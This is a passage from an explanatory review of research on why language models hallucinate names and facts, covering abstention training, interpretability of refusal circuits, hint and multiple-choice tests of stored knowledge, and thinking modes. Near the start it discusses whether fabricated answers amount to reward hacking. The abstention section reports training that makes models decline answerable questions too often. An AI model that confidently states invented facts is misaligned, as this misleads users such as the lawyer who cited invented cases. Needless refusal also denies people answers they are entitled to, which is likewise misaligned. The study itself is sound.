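The exam argument shows that guessing is the best strategy under most marking schemes, but it doesn't show how often models guess for that reason. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for answering, without an experiment to separate them. Comparing o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini can't separate them either, because the two models probably differ in many other ways.

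Some of the habit probably comes from pretraining. People who write web pages seldom mention what they don't know, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) notes that base models rarely express doubt. Rewards for guessing may therefore preserve the habit more than create it. This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' view. They use the statistics of pretraining, such as their bound for facts that appear only once, to explain where hallucinations come from, and scoring to explain why post-training doesn't remove them.

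*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the scoring explanation altogether. It argues that a language model can only generate text, so it never chooses whether to answer and can only guess. But "I don't know" is also text. The scoring explanation assumes only that training can make those words more or less likely, as it can with any other reply. One model abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions, so it could clearly produce such replies.

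### How a familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it answers a question or declines to. The researchers broke its internal activity into features, patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept, such as Michael Jordan or the state of Texas. They could then strengthen or suppress a feature and see how the reply changed.

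The researchers found that this model declines to answer by default because a group of "can't answer" features is active unless something suppresses it. When a question is about a familiar person, features for familiar names suppress that group, and the model answers. It named basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

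The mechanism can also fail when researchers don't interfere with it. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features, although the model apparently couldn't name any of his papers. It declined to answer when the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough. The model declined without this intervention when asked for a paper by a less famous researcher.

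Some interventions failed. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names, for example, didn't stop the model from answering about Jordan. The changes that worked were often far larger than the features' normal activity, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. So the circuit is probably real but incomplete.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar signals in small open models from Google and Meta (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if a model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They examined the model's internal activity at the last token of each name. One pattern appeared almost only with known names and another almost only with unknown ones, across all four categories. The "unknown" pattern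 appeared for the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and for "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist.

The researchers then asked Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, 100 questions about unknown items. The model declined to answer almost every time when they strengthened the "unknown" pattern, and much less often when they removed it. Strengthening the "known" pattern had only a slight effect, and all the effects were weaker in larger models. The patterns came from the base model but also influenced refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training connected an existing familiarity signal to the words "I don't know".

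In other models, the push to answer seems to come first. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that have no answer, or whose answer is missing from the text supplied. They compared the scores each model gave, before it wrote anything, to the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the model went on to do whichever scored higher. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11% to 41%.

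Nguyen and colleagues traced this preference to a small share of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in earlier layers made the model more likely to answer. Components in later layers made it less likely to, but often not by enough to reverse the preference. The order is nearly the opposite in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines by default until familiarity overrides that default. The models and questions were different, so there may be no single mechanism.

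### A question with no name to recognise

In the experiments with familiar names, the question always included the name, but a half-remembered question lacks the name the user is trying to recall. Neither Anthropic nor Ferrando and colleagues tested such questions, so the rest of this reasoning is inference.

If no name suppresses the default refusal, a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku ought to decline most questions about half-remembered people. When it gives a name instead, something else must have suppressed the "can't answer" features, possibly a different name in the question. The O'Connell query mentions Whoopi Goldberg, whom any large model will recognise, and her name might make the model more likely to answer a question about somebody else.

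A candidate that the model activates before it writes anything could also switch off the refusal. When Anthropic's researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which the question doesn't mention, before answering "Austin". A description of an actor connected with games and money might activate features for Drew Carey in the same way. If so, his fame could both make him a likely wrong answer and switch off the refusal.

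A researcher could test the idea about Goldberg by replacing her name with an invented one and counting how often the model declines to answer. Testing the idea about Carey would require looking at the model's internal features.

Another of Ferrando and colleagues' results might also apply to questions without names. They looked for a sign of uncertainty at a token that comes after the whole question and before the reply. One feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Given one question of each kind, it would pick out the one about to go wrong about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Their questions did contain names, but a description could produce a similar signal. (Whether models can report their own recall failures in words is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

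### Training models to abstain

If rewards encourage guessing, changing the rewards should reduce it. Several groups have tried this since 2025, and most of them got fewer wrong answers but also somewhat fewer right ones.

*TruthRL* (2025) gives a model 1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. The usual alternative gives −1 for anything except a right answer, so a model gains nothing by admitting ignorance. TruthRL's scheme is the same as Kalai and colleagues' rule with *t* = 0.5.

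How much this helps depends on which questions the model declines. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, applied TruthRL to three open models and tested them on three sets of factual questions. On average, the original models had wrongly answered about 84% of the questions that the trained models declined. They had answered the other 16% correctly, so the user lost a correct answer when the trained models declined those.

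In another experiment, a program filtered the original models' answers without retraining them. It generated several answers to each question and withheld the reply if they differed too much in meaning. About 85% of the withheld answers were wrong, so the filter chose what to withhold as well as TruthRL's training did. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that it also made the answers more accurate.

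Zhang, Wang and colleagues got their best results by training a model only for accuracy and then adding a filter that reads the model's internal activity. When this method and TruthRL answered the same number of questions, the filtered model's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower. A filter is also easier to adjust. A developer can make it stricter for legal questions than for film trivia by changing a threshold, whereas TruthRL's answer rate barely changed even when the researchers retrained models with different rewards for abstaining.

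*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports how such training changed a small model's answers to the PopQA questions described earlier. After training, the model, Qwen3-8B, declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, and the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. For every 100 questions, it gave about 18 right answers and 27 wrong ones, and abstained on 55. Before training, it rarely abstained, so at most 22 answers were right and most of the rest were wrong. The training therefore removed many wrong answers and lost at most about four right ones, but most of the answers the model still gave were wrong.

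Other researchers found a worse trade-off. *KARL* warns that explicit rewards for abstaining still make models decline too often and lower their overall accuracy. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information, reports that a fixed reward for refusing made answers more reliable but severely reduced the number of correct ones. Adding refusals to the training examples did less harm. When 10% of the examples were refusals, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 53.0% to 59.3%, while accuracy across all questions fell only from 53.0% to 52.5%. Tripling that share didn't make the model refuse more often.

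*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) is more positive. It reports that moderate rewards for answering "I don't know" reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Teaching a model to follow a stated confidence target has been harder. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model with Kalai and colleagues' instruction in the prompt and a randomly chosen target, *t*, each time. In preliminary tests, the refusal rate hardly changed with *t*. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method that lets models adapt to the target. With such a model, someone trying to identify a half-remembered actor could set a low target and get a guess, while a lawyer could set a high one.

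All these methods are limited by how well a program can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration isn't enough for this. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 60%, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which answers to withhold.

Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 75 of 100 questions right. The model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 71% of the time. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers, leaving 36 of the 75. In the studies they reviewed, the rate at which models were more confident in the right answer was usually between 70% and 85%. Even at 85%, the model would have to withhold about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss would be small only above 95%.

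Newer models may distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than this. Google's latest models have a low hallucination rate, but that rate doesn't measure how many correct answers they withhold.

### Refusal, labelled guess or short list

A model that always admitted when it didn't know still wouldn't supply the missing name. "I don't know" is honest, but it isn't much help to someone trying to identify a half-remembered actor. A wrong suggestion does them little harm if they realise it's only a suggestion, because they can check it against a photograph in a few seconds. But a refusal would have been much better for the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

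Yona and colleagues argue that models should offer guesses and say how sure they are. They define a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a wrong name offered as a possibility doesn't count as one. The wording should reflect how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. "I'm sure it's Drew Carey" would mean the model nearly always gives that name, and "it might be Drew Carey" would mean it often gives others. They call this faithful uncertainty, and they think it is more achievable than abstaining only when wrong, because the model only has to match its wording to its own confidence, not to the facts.

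This would help only if the hedges varied from answer to answer. If a model adds "I may be mistaken" to everything, the asker can't tell which answers to doubt. A model might also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare, regardless of how uncertain it is. Some errors would also remain, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Yona and colleagues argue that a hedge can be brief and apply to a single name or date, in response to the possible objection that people prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging annoying. The objection is even weaker when the asker only half-remembers something, because they have usually hedged in their question too.

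A short list may be better than a single labelled guess. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives Drew Carey a 40% chance of being the right man, Jerry O'Connell 30% and a third actor 10%. A single guess of Carey would be right 40% of the time, labelled or not. A list of all three would contain the right name 80% of the time. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule with *t* = 0.75, the model would have to decline, and the asker would never see O'Connell's name.

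The list works only if the asker recognises the right name. If they did so 90% of the time when they saw it, the list would lead them to it 72% of the time and the single guess 36%. The earlier research on people with a word on the tip of their tongue showed that recognition is often less reliable than that. A longer list also gives the asker more chances to accept a wrong name.

The model can make the choice easier by giving the clue that each name depends on. With an answer like "Jerry O'Connell, if the talk show was *The Talk*", the asker can see which clue the model used and check it. Kalai and colleagues mention asking a question as another way to signal uncertainty, and here the model could ask whether the programme was *The Talk*.

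## Is the missing name stored? Tests with hints and multiple choice

If a model never learned a name, a hint should bring it out only by luck. If the name is in its parameters but the description doesn't lead to it, a single letter or a list of options may be enough. Tests of this kind can therefore separate the first explanation, that the model never learned the fact, from the explanations that blame direction or fame. (A model that guesses instead of admitting ignorance could be doing so in either case.)

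### How much the models had encoded

Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 Wikipedia facts and gave it to 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Each fact has ten questions: the two encoding tests and four ordinary questions described earlier, plus a multiple-choice version of each ordinary question. Each model answered them both with and without thinking, which produced about 4.5 million replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the replies, and another grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.

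One of the facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band from the 1980s. The encoding test gives the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where it says that three former members of another band, Friends Again, started the band "along with bassist". A model that supplies "Bobby Paterson" has encoded the fact. The direct questions ask who the bassist was, and the reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again. A model recalls the fact if it has encoded it and passes all four ordinary questions.

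These are the results for six of the models without thinking. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 13.4% |

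Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but between a quarter and a third of all the facts were ones they had encoded and could not recall. More than nine in ten of Gemini 3 Pro's failures involved facts it had encoded, compared with about one in seven for Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model. When the largest models fail, they have usually stored the fact but can't produce it, whereas the smallest usually haven't stored it. In an August 2026 summary of the work, Calderon and colleagues say the bottleneck is moving from acquiring knowledge to using it.

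All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models may well have encoded even more. But newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.2, released after GPT-5, did worse on both measures.

### Did the passage give the answer away?

The passages have a median length of 100 words, which may be enough context for a model to infer the missing words without having learned the fact. The test would then overstate how much the model had encoded.

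Besides switching thinking off, Calderon and colleagues had a model select the facts and told it to reject easy ones, such as the country that follows "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". Further checks removed candidates with ambiguous or guessable answers, leaving 12,031 of 33,709, and later steps removed most of those.

The standard was still fairly loose. One example of a suitable fact in the instructions is about the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens. The passage says the stadium was refurbished and then hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of something, and the answer is the first modern Olympics. Many people who had never heard of the stadium could guess that. The name of a bassist in a Scottish band is much harder to infer.

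Given the same passages, Gemma 3 1B had encoded only 14% of the facts by this test, so most passages don't simply contain the answer. But a stronger model is also better at guessing, so this result can't show how much guessing helped Gemini 3 Pro. A better control would use passages about events after the models' training ended. The share a model completed correctly would show how often it can guess the answer from context alone.

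Calderon and colleagues tried a much stricter pass mark, which required more than 99% of the gradable replies to an encoding task to be right. By this measure, the strongest models had still encoded nearly all the facts. Lucky guesses between several plausible answers are therefore an unlikely explanation, although a model could pass by making the same correct inference every time.

### How large is the gap between encoding and recall?

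The definitions themselves widen the gap, because a model needs to pass only one of the two encoding tests but all four ordinary questions. Suppose that a model has a 92% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and that its results on different questions are independent. Then

share encoded = 1 − 0.08<sup>2</sup> = 99.4%

share passing all four questions = 0.92<sup>4</sup> = 71.6%

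These are close to Gemini 3 Pro's actual figures, although a bare question is no harder than a passage for this imaginary model. Real results aren't independent, because a model that can answer one wording of a question can often answer the other. The scoring rule therefore probably explains only part of the gap, but its size shouldn't be taken at face value.

The figures for each direction are easier to interpret. Among the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%, as mentioned earlier. From the table, it passed all four for about 65%. It must therefore have passed in at least one direction for

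82.9% + 74% − 65% ≈ 92%

and failed in both directions for only about 8%. Most of the facts that GPT-5 had "lost" were within reach from one side.

A person trying to recall a name usually needs the reverse direction, so the 26% failure rate on reverse questions is the relevant one for them. That is still high, given that the questions were precise and accurate and the model had already completed the fact.

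### Rare facts are mostly stored too

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points.

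Out of 100 rare facts, the model hadn't encoded about 5, and it had encoded about 35 others but couldn't recall them. Rarity had a larger relative effect on encoding, where failures rose elevenfold, but they rose from only 0.5%. Few of this model's errors therefore happened because it never learned the fact, even for pages that hardly anyone reads.

The explanation that a model never stored the name works better in other cases. Gemma 3 27B failed to encode about 23% of all the facts, and the gap in encoding between popular and rare facts was much wider in the smaller models. Subjects with their own Wikipedia articles also aren't very obscure, and developers probably give Wikipedia extra weight in training. Li's hardest questions may well concern more obscure facts that even large models haven't stored.

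### Why models recognise names they can't produce

Multiple choice removed the disadvantage of reverse questions. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without the link from description to name should struggle in any format. They conclude that the models have the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

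There is another possible explanation for this result. When the options include "Love and Money", the model can start from the band and check whether Bobby Paterson was its bassist, which is the direction in which it learned the fact. Without a list, it would have to try every band this way, but here it has only four options to check. A model with no reverse link at all could therefore do well on these questions.

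Some reverse questions were also easy to answer by elimination. In the example, one of the wrong options is Friends Again, which appears in the question as a different band.

Both readings imply that the model has stored the fact, but the fix depends on which is right. If the reverse link exists but is weak, better prompts or post-training might strengthen it. If the link is missing, the model would need training on text in the other order or a source of candidate names.

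### Twenty-one failures and a first letter

A hint gives away less than a list of options because the model must still produce the answer. In the word study mentioned earlier, Xia and colleagues gave six open models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words. They reworded the definitions so that a model couldn't just match them to dictionary entries.

Each model attempted every word 21 times, once choosing the most likely token at each step and 20 times using random sampling. For 15% to 29% of the English words, depending on the model, none of the attempts produced an acceptable answer. The figure for Chinese was higher, at 57% to 72%, partly because the researchers had made the Chinese set harder.

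The models recognised most of these words. When the researchers showed four options in four different orders, the models picked the right word at least three times for 89% of their English failures and 78% of their Chinese ones, compared with about 24% expected by chance.

But a model can pass this test by working out which option best fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, the models consistently chose the replacement in 28% to 41% of cases. Xia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on hints. For the failures that the recognition test had clearly classified, they gave the model the word's first letter, or its first character in Chinese.

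The table shows how often the model then produced the word in at least one of its new attempts.

| New attempts | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The attempts without a hint are the right baseline, because a word that a model produces once in 50 tries will often be missing from 21 attempts and then turn up later by chance. Over that baseline, hinting the correct letter added 50 percentage points in English, and hinting the correct character added 30 in Chinese. The improvement appeared in every model.

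In the clearest single case, Qwen2.5-72B was asked to name the belief that countries should run their international relations on their own, without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. The right answer was "unilateralism", which the model picked from four options whatever their order. When told that the word began with "u", it produced "unilateralism" 20 times out of 20. It never did so without the letter or with a wrong one. Xia and colleagues note that this case is unusually clean.

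The third explanation seems to apply here. "Isolationism" fits much of the definition and is probably the more familiar word, so the model gives it every time until the letter rules it out.

It also raises the possibility that many definitions fit more than one word, in which case the hint would only indicate which acceptable answer the researchers wanted. Three of the researchers checked 640 English words that models had failed to produce. Only 330 had definitions that a majority judged to fit a single word, so the original failure rates are probably too high. But the correct letter still added 50.5 points on those 330 words, almost the same as on the whole set, so ambiguity can't explain the effect of the hint.

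### Finding a stored link or searching for a word that fits

The hint could work in two ways. The model may already have a link from the definition to the word, but one too weak to produce the word until the letter strengthens it. Xia and colleagues call this retrieval. Or the model may have no such link and may search the words that begin with "u" for one that fits the definition, which they call constrained search.

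Both accounts require the model to have stored the word and its meaning, so both count against the explanation that it never learned them. But constrained search needs only the link from the word to its meaning, so it would be compatible with the reversal curse, as would success on a multiple-choice question.

To test what a hint can help models retrieve, the researchers gave them the first letter of an invented word and a definition. The models produced the invented word in 0 of 1,600 English cases and 1 of 1,596 Chinese cases, which shows that they weren't assembling random strings to fit the hint. The result is weak evidence for anything more, because nobody could work out a particular invented word from one letter, and the prompt asked for a real word.

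A harder control used decoys, real words that partly fit the definition but aren't the answer. The four models tested produced the decoy for 14% to 21% of English items when given its first letter, and the right word for 53% to 73% of the same items when given that word's first letter. Part of this gap arose because the scoring accepted several synonyms for the right word but only one string for the decoy. With equal scoring, the models produced the right word 2.0 to 2.9 times as often as the decoy in English and 1.6 to 2.0 times as often in Chinese.

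Constrained search would also produce this result, since decoys usually fit the definition less well. So the researchers compared right words with decoys that fit about equally well. In English, the models still produced 61.8% of the right words and 32.9% of the decoys, which a search for a fitting word wouldn't explain. But the comparison involved only 44 items, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 48 percentage points. In Chinese, the rates were almost the same, at 32.0% and 30.8%.

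If the first-letter hint worked only by narrowing the search, letters that begin few English words should help much more than letters that begin many. In another test, the success rate was 65% for the least common third of first letters and 56% for the most common third, a fairly small difference.

The English results somewhat favour retrieval, and the Chinese results are inconclusive. But the English preference could also arise because the right word appears alongside the words of its definition more often in training text than an equally fitting decoy does.

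The Chinese results also weakened under stricter scoring, which counted a word as recognised only if the model also picked it from harder options and defined it correctly. For four of the models, the ratio of recognised to unrecognised failures then fell from 10.0 to 3.9 in English and from 4.3 to 1.7 in Chinese. Under the strictest count, the Chinese ratio fell below 1. Xia and colleagues treat Chinese as a boundary case. The two sets of words came from different dictionaries, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the language.

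### Do hints work for names?

The word study has two serious limits as evidence about half-remembered people. It excluded proper names because people recall them differently from ordinary words, and its hint had almost no effect when the researchers tried it on material from outside the dictionary.

That extra test used 300 facts: 120 capital cities, 90 products of two-digit numbers and 90 chemical elements. When any of four models failed to produce an answer but could recognise it, the researchers gave the model the correct first letter or digit. The models then produced only 2.0% of these answers, compared with 1.3% after a wrong hint. For English words, the figures were 63% and 5%.

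Xia and colleagues suggest that the hint works only for word forms and not for material that a model can derive from the question. That explanation fits multiplication but not capital cities, which nobody can derive from the question. The kinds of facts the models missed may explain the result better. Each model failed on 96 to 101 of the 300 facts, close to the number of multiplications, so most of the failures may have been arithmetic. If so, we can learn very little about names from the test.

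*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from hints on ordinary trivia questions. The researchers placed the first token of the right answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions, whose answers included people, places and dates.

The single-token hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors among answers of at least two tokens. The share was 40% to 50% in every model except the three least accurate. A random token lowered accuracy, so merely starting the reply doesn't help. The hint also improved accuracy in all seven languages of a separate set.

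These results make it unlikely that hints fail on facts in general. But a token can reveal much more than a letter. In the earlier example, the first token of Jerry O'Connell's name is "Jerry", and a model that knows the man is an actor could guess the rest. First tokens averaged a few characters on the English questions. Longer tokens helped more, but the hint still worked when the token was a single character.

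Sok and colleagues recognised that a hint gives information. Someone asked for the host city of the 1900 Olympics could guess "Paris" after being told that it starts with "P", without knowing anything about those Games. To control for this, they paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's. They matched the two tokens so that the model gave them about the same probability before the hint, and they excluded questions where the model's top candidates already included the correct first token.

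If a model had stored nothing about the answer, it should continue "P" for Paris and "L" for London with equal confidence. The four models tested were more confident after the correct start for 60% to 67% of the questions, where chance would give 50%. They therefore had some stored information about these answers that they hadn't used. The preference was modest, though, so much of the hint's benefit on these hard questions may still come from the information it gives.

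The models could also rarely work out on their own how the right answer began. The researchers started Llama 3.1 8B's answers with each of 36 possible first characters, then picked the answer the model scored highest. A right answer was among the candidates for two-thirds of the questions, but accuracy improved only a little because the model usually scored its original wrong answer higher. As with "isolationism", it could produce the right answer once the wrong one was ruled out, but it had no good way to do that on its own.

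### Signs of an answer inside the model

If a hint can bring out a name, the model may already contain signs of it. *Inside-Out* (2025), by Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, is one of the main studies of such hidden knowledge. It measures knowledge by how often a model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, and compares scores from the model's internal workings with scores based on its outputs. It found that models consistently know more by the internal measure, though the size of the gap varies.

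In the most extreme cases, the model's knowledge of an answer was perfect by this measure, but it was very unlikely to produce the answer even once in repeated attempts. Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly would not help in such cases, because the right name would almost never appear among the replies for a user or a program to pick out.

A program trained to read a model's internal activity can detect patterns that the model never uses when it writes. Hidden knowledge found this way is therefore weaker evidence that the name is stored than the model writing the name after a hint.

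Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, examined the internal activity of three small models as they read descriptions of 200 everyday objects. After a description, each model's activity was, more often than chance would predict, closer to its activity for the right name than to its activity for similar names. Copying the activity for a whole description into a neutral prompt also made the right name more likely.

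The evidence was weaker with other methods. Copying the activity from a single position had little effect in the middle of the network, and an attempt to make the model put the internal state into words scored near chance. For names that the models failed to produce, the study tested only whether the activity stayed similar when the description was reworded, and the results differed between models. The study therefore supports the idea that a description can activate a name, but it leaves open whether this happens when the model gives the wrong name.

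### Can a model say that it knows the word but can't recall it?

A person with a name on the tip of their tongue can say so. If a chatbot could do the same, the user would know that a hint might help. Xia and colleagues tested whether models can do this by letting them reply with the word, with "TOT" (tip of the tongue) if they knew it but couldn't retrieve it, or with "DK" if they didn't know it.

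The researchers then checked whether the models chose "TOT" more often for failures they could recognise than for failures they couldn't. They used an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of "TOT" when the model recognises the word / odds of "TOT" when it doesn't

A ratio of 1 means that the report carries no information about whether the model can recognise the word. When the researchers asked for the report after telling the model its first answer was wrong, the ratio was 1.06, with a plausible range from 0.75 to 1.50. They therefore found no detectable connection, although a weak one remains possible.

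How often a model said "TOT" depended mostly on its model family. Across 14 models and the 1,503 English words, the count ranged from 4 for Gemma 3 27B to 1,468 for Mistral 7B. The number of words that the models failed to produce but could recognise varied far less, from 132 to 521. The wording of the question also mattered. Llama 3.1 70B said "TOT" only 10 times in a fresh conversation, but after being told its answer was wrong, it said "TOT" for 78% of the words it failed to produce but could recognise. In the "unilateralism" case, the model repeated "isolationism" when it had the chance to say "TOT", and after being told this was wrong, it said it didn't know the word.

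Signals computed from the model did better at the simpler task of telling words the model failed to produce from words it produced. The table shows how often each signal would correctly pick out the failure when given one word of each kind, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Signal | Picks out the failure |
|---|---|
| How much the model's 20 answers vary | 73–81% |
| Probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct | 72–84% |
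| A program that reads the model's internal activity | 58–72% |
| Confidence from 0 to 100, as stated by the model | 50–59% |

Of these signals, only the model's stated confidence was close to useless. The researchers asked for it before the model tried to answer, whereas the two best signals need at least one finished answer. None of the signals reliably distinguished recognised failures from unrecognised ones. A developer could therefore use the other signals to warn that a name is doubtful, but could not use any of them to predict whether a hint would help.

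The signals may also have little to do with self-knowledge. The other five models' failure rate on the same word was a better guide, with a success rate of 86% to 93%, than the model's own internal activity. Some words are hard, and a program can detect that difficulty even if the model has no special access to its own memory.

An ordinary user can't see these numbers but can approximate the one at the top of the table by asking the same question in several new conversations. This wouldn't have shown that "isolationism" was wrong, because the model gave that answer all 21 times.

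### How this compares with people

Like people with a word on the tip of their tongue, models fail to produce words that they can recognise, and the first sound or letter often helps both. The comparison can't go much further, because Xia and colleagues didn't test any people on their definitions, which they call the decisive missing control. The human figures they cite come from studies with different questions and procedures.

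Those figures suggest that the models' pattern is more extreme. In one human study that Xia and colleagues cite, people picked the right answer from four options for only 33.7% of the general-knowledge questions they couldn't answer, when guessing would give 25%. The models recognised 78% to 89% of the words they couldn't produce. Because of this large gap, the researchers avoid calling the models' condition a tip-of-the-tongue state. They say only that the word is available but not accessible, a distinction psychologists have made about human memory since the 1960s. But the gap may come as much from the questions as from any difference in memory. The models' test used dictionary definitions, which help identify the right option, while a question about an unfamiliar fact may give no such help.

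People's reports seem more informative than the models'. In the research described earlier, people with the tip-of-the-tongue feeling later recognised the answer 55% of the time, compared with 42% for people without it. The odds ratio is about 1.7, above the plausible range for the models.

People and models also behave differently when recall fails. In the photograph study by He, Kim and colleagues, people who recognised a celebrity but couldn't recall the name seldom gave a wrong one, whereas the models in the word study nearly always answered with some word.

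People sometimes half-remember the first letter of a name themselves, which raises a practical question about whether to pass it on to the model. The English results allow a rough estimate. If the asker's letter is right with probability *p*, the chance that the model finds the word is

61.6% × *p* + 4.8% × (1 − *p*)

compared with 11.2% if the asker leaves the letter out. The letter helps on average if *p* is above about 11%. That is roughly how often people's first-letter guesses were right in the recent experiments with the tip-of-the-tongue feeling, so such a guess would make no difference on average. Brown and McNeill's students were right 57% of the time about words they did know, and at that rate the chance of success would more than triple, to about 37%.

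These figures come from ordinary words that fairly small models had already failed to produce. They are based on 20 attempts, while a user normally sees one. A user can avoid the risk by asking twice in separate conversations, once with the letter and once without it.

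## Does time to think bring the name back?

Letting a model think before it answers is another way to check whether a missing name is stored. Thinking helps with a maths problem because the model can work through the steps, but a model that never learned who wrote a particular novel can't deduce the author's name. If thinking produces the right name, the name was probably already in the model's parameters and the model had failed to recall it.

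### The same models with thinking on and off

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that can run with or without thinking: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so it stores the same facts in both.

The researchers used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates. The EntityQuestions questions ask who wrote a work, who someone is married to, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. The researchers chose these four kinds because each has many possible answers, which makes lucky guesses rare.

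They sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If a model gave *n* answers to a question and *c* of them were right, then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. Suppose that a model names Jerry O'Connell in 2 of 10 answers. One answer picked at random has a 20% chance of being right. The chance that three of the ten are all wrong is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%, so pass@3 is about 53%.

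Comparing accuracy with and without thinking at large values of *k*, the number of tries, helps to show whether thinking brings out new answers or makes existing ones more likely. Suppose that a model gives the right name in 2% of tries without thinking and 20% with it. In 100 tries without thinking, it would still have about an 87% chance of finding the name at least once, so thinking has only made an answer the model could already give more likely. If a wide gap remains at 100 tries, thinking is bringing out answers that the model would otherwise almost never give.

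The gap remained. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the advantage often grew with *k*. Pass@k nearly doubled in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified.

Pass@100 can reward guessing. Some SimpleQA questions ask for a year, and a model that names a different recent year each time will eventually get it right. Thinking also helped on EntityQuestions, where this is much less of a problem. Calderon and colleagues also ruled out more varied answers as the main reason thinking helps in models trained to think.

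Another objection is that some of the questions may contain hidden steps. According to the dataset's own labels, about 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that thinking helped more on the questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps than on the rest. There were few such questions, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

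Weaker models gained more from thinking, relative to their scores without it. Gekhman and colleagues infer that more capable models are better at using their stored knowledge when they answer without thinking first.

### "Let me think", over and over

Thinking could help even if its content were useless. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so when it replies without thinking, it does very little calculation before producing a name. Each extra token adds another round of calculation, which can use the results of earlier rounds. Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer.

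To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking on each question with the sentence "Let me think," repeated to the same length as the original, then had the model answer. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer.

| What the model wrote before answering | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

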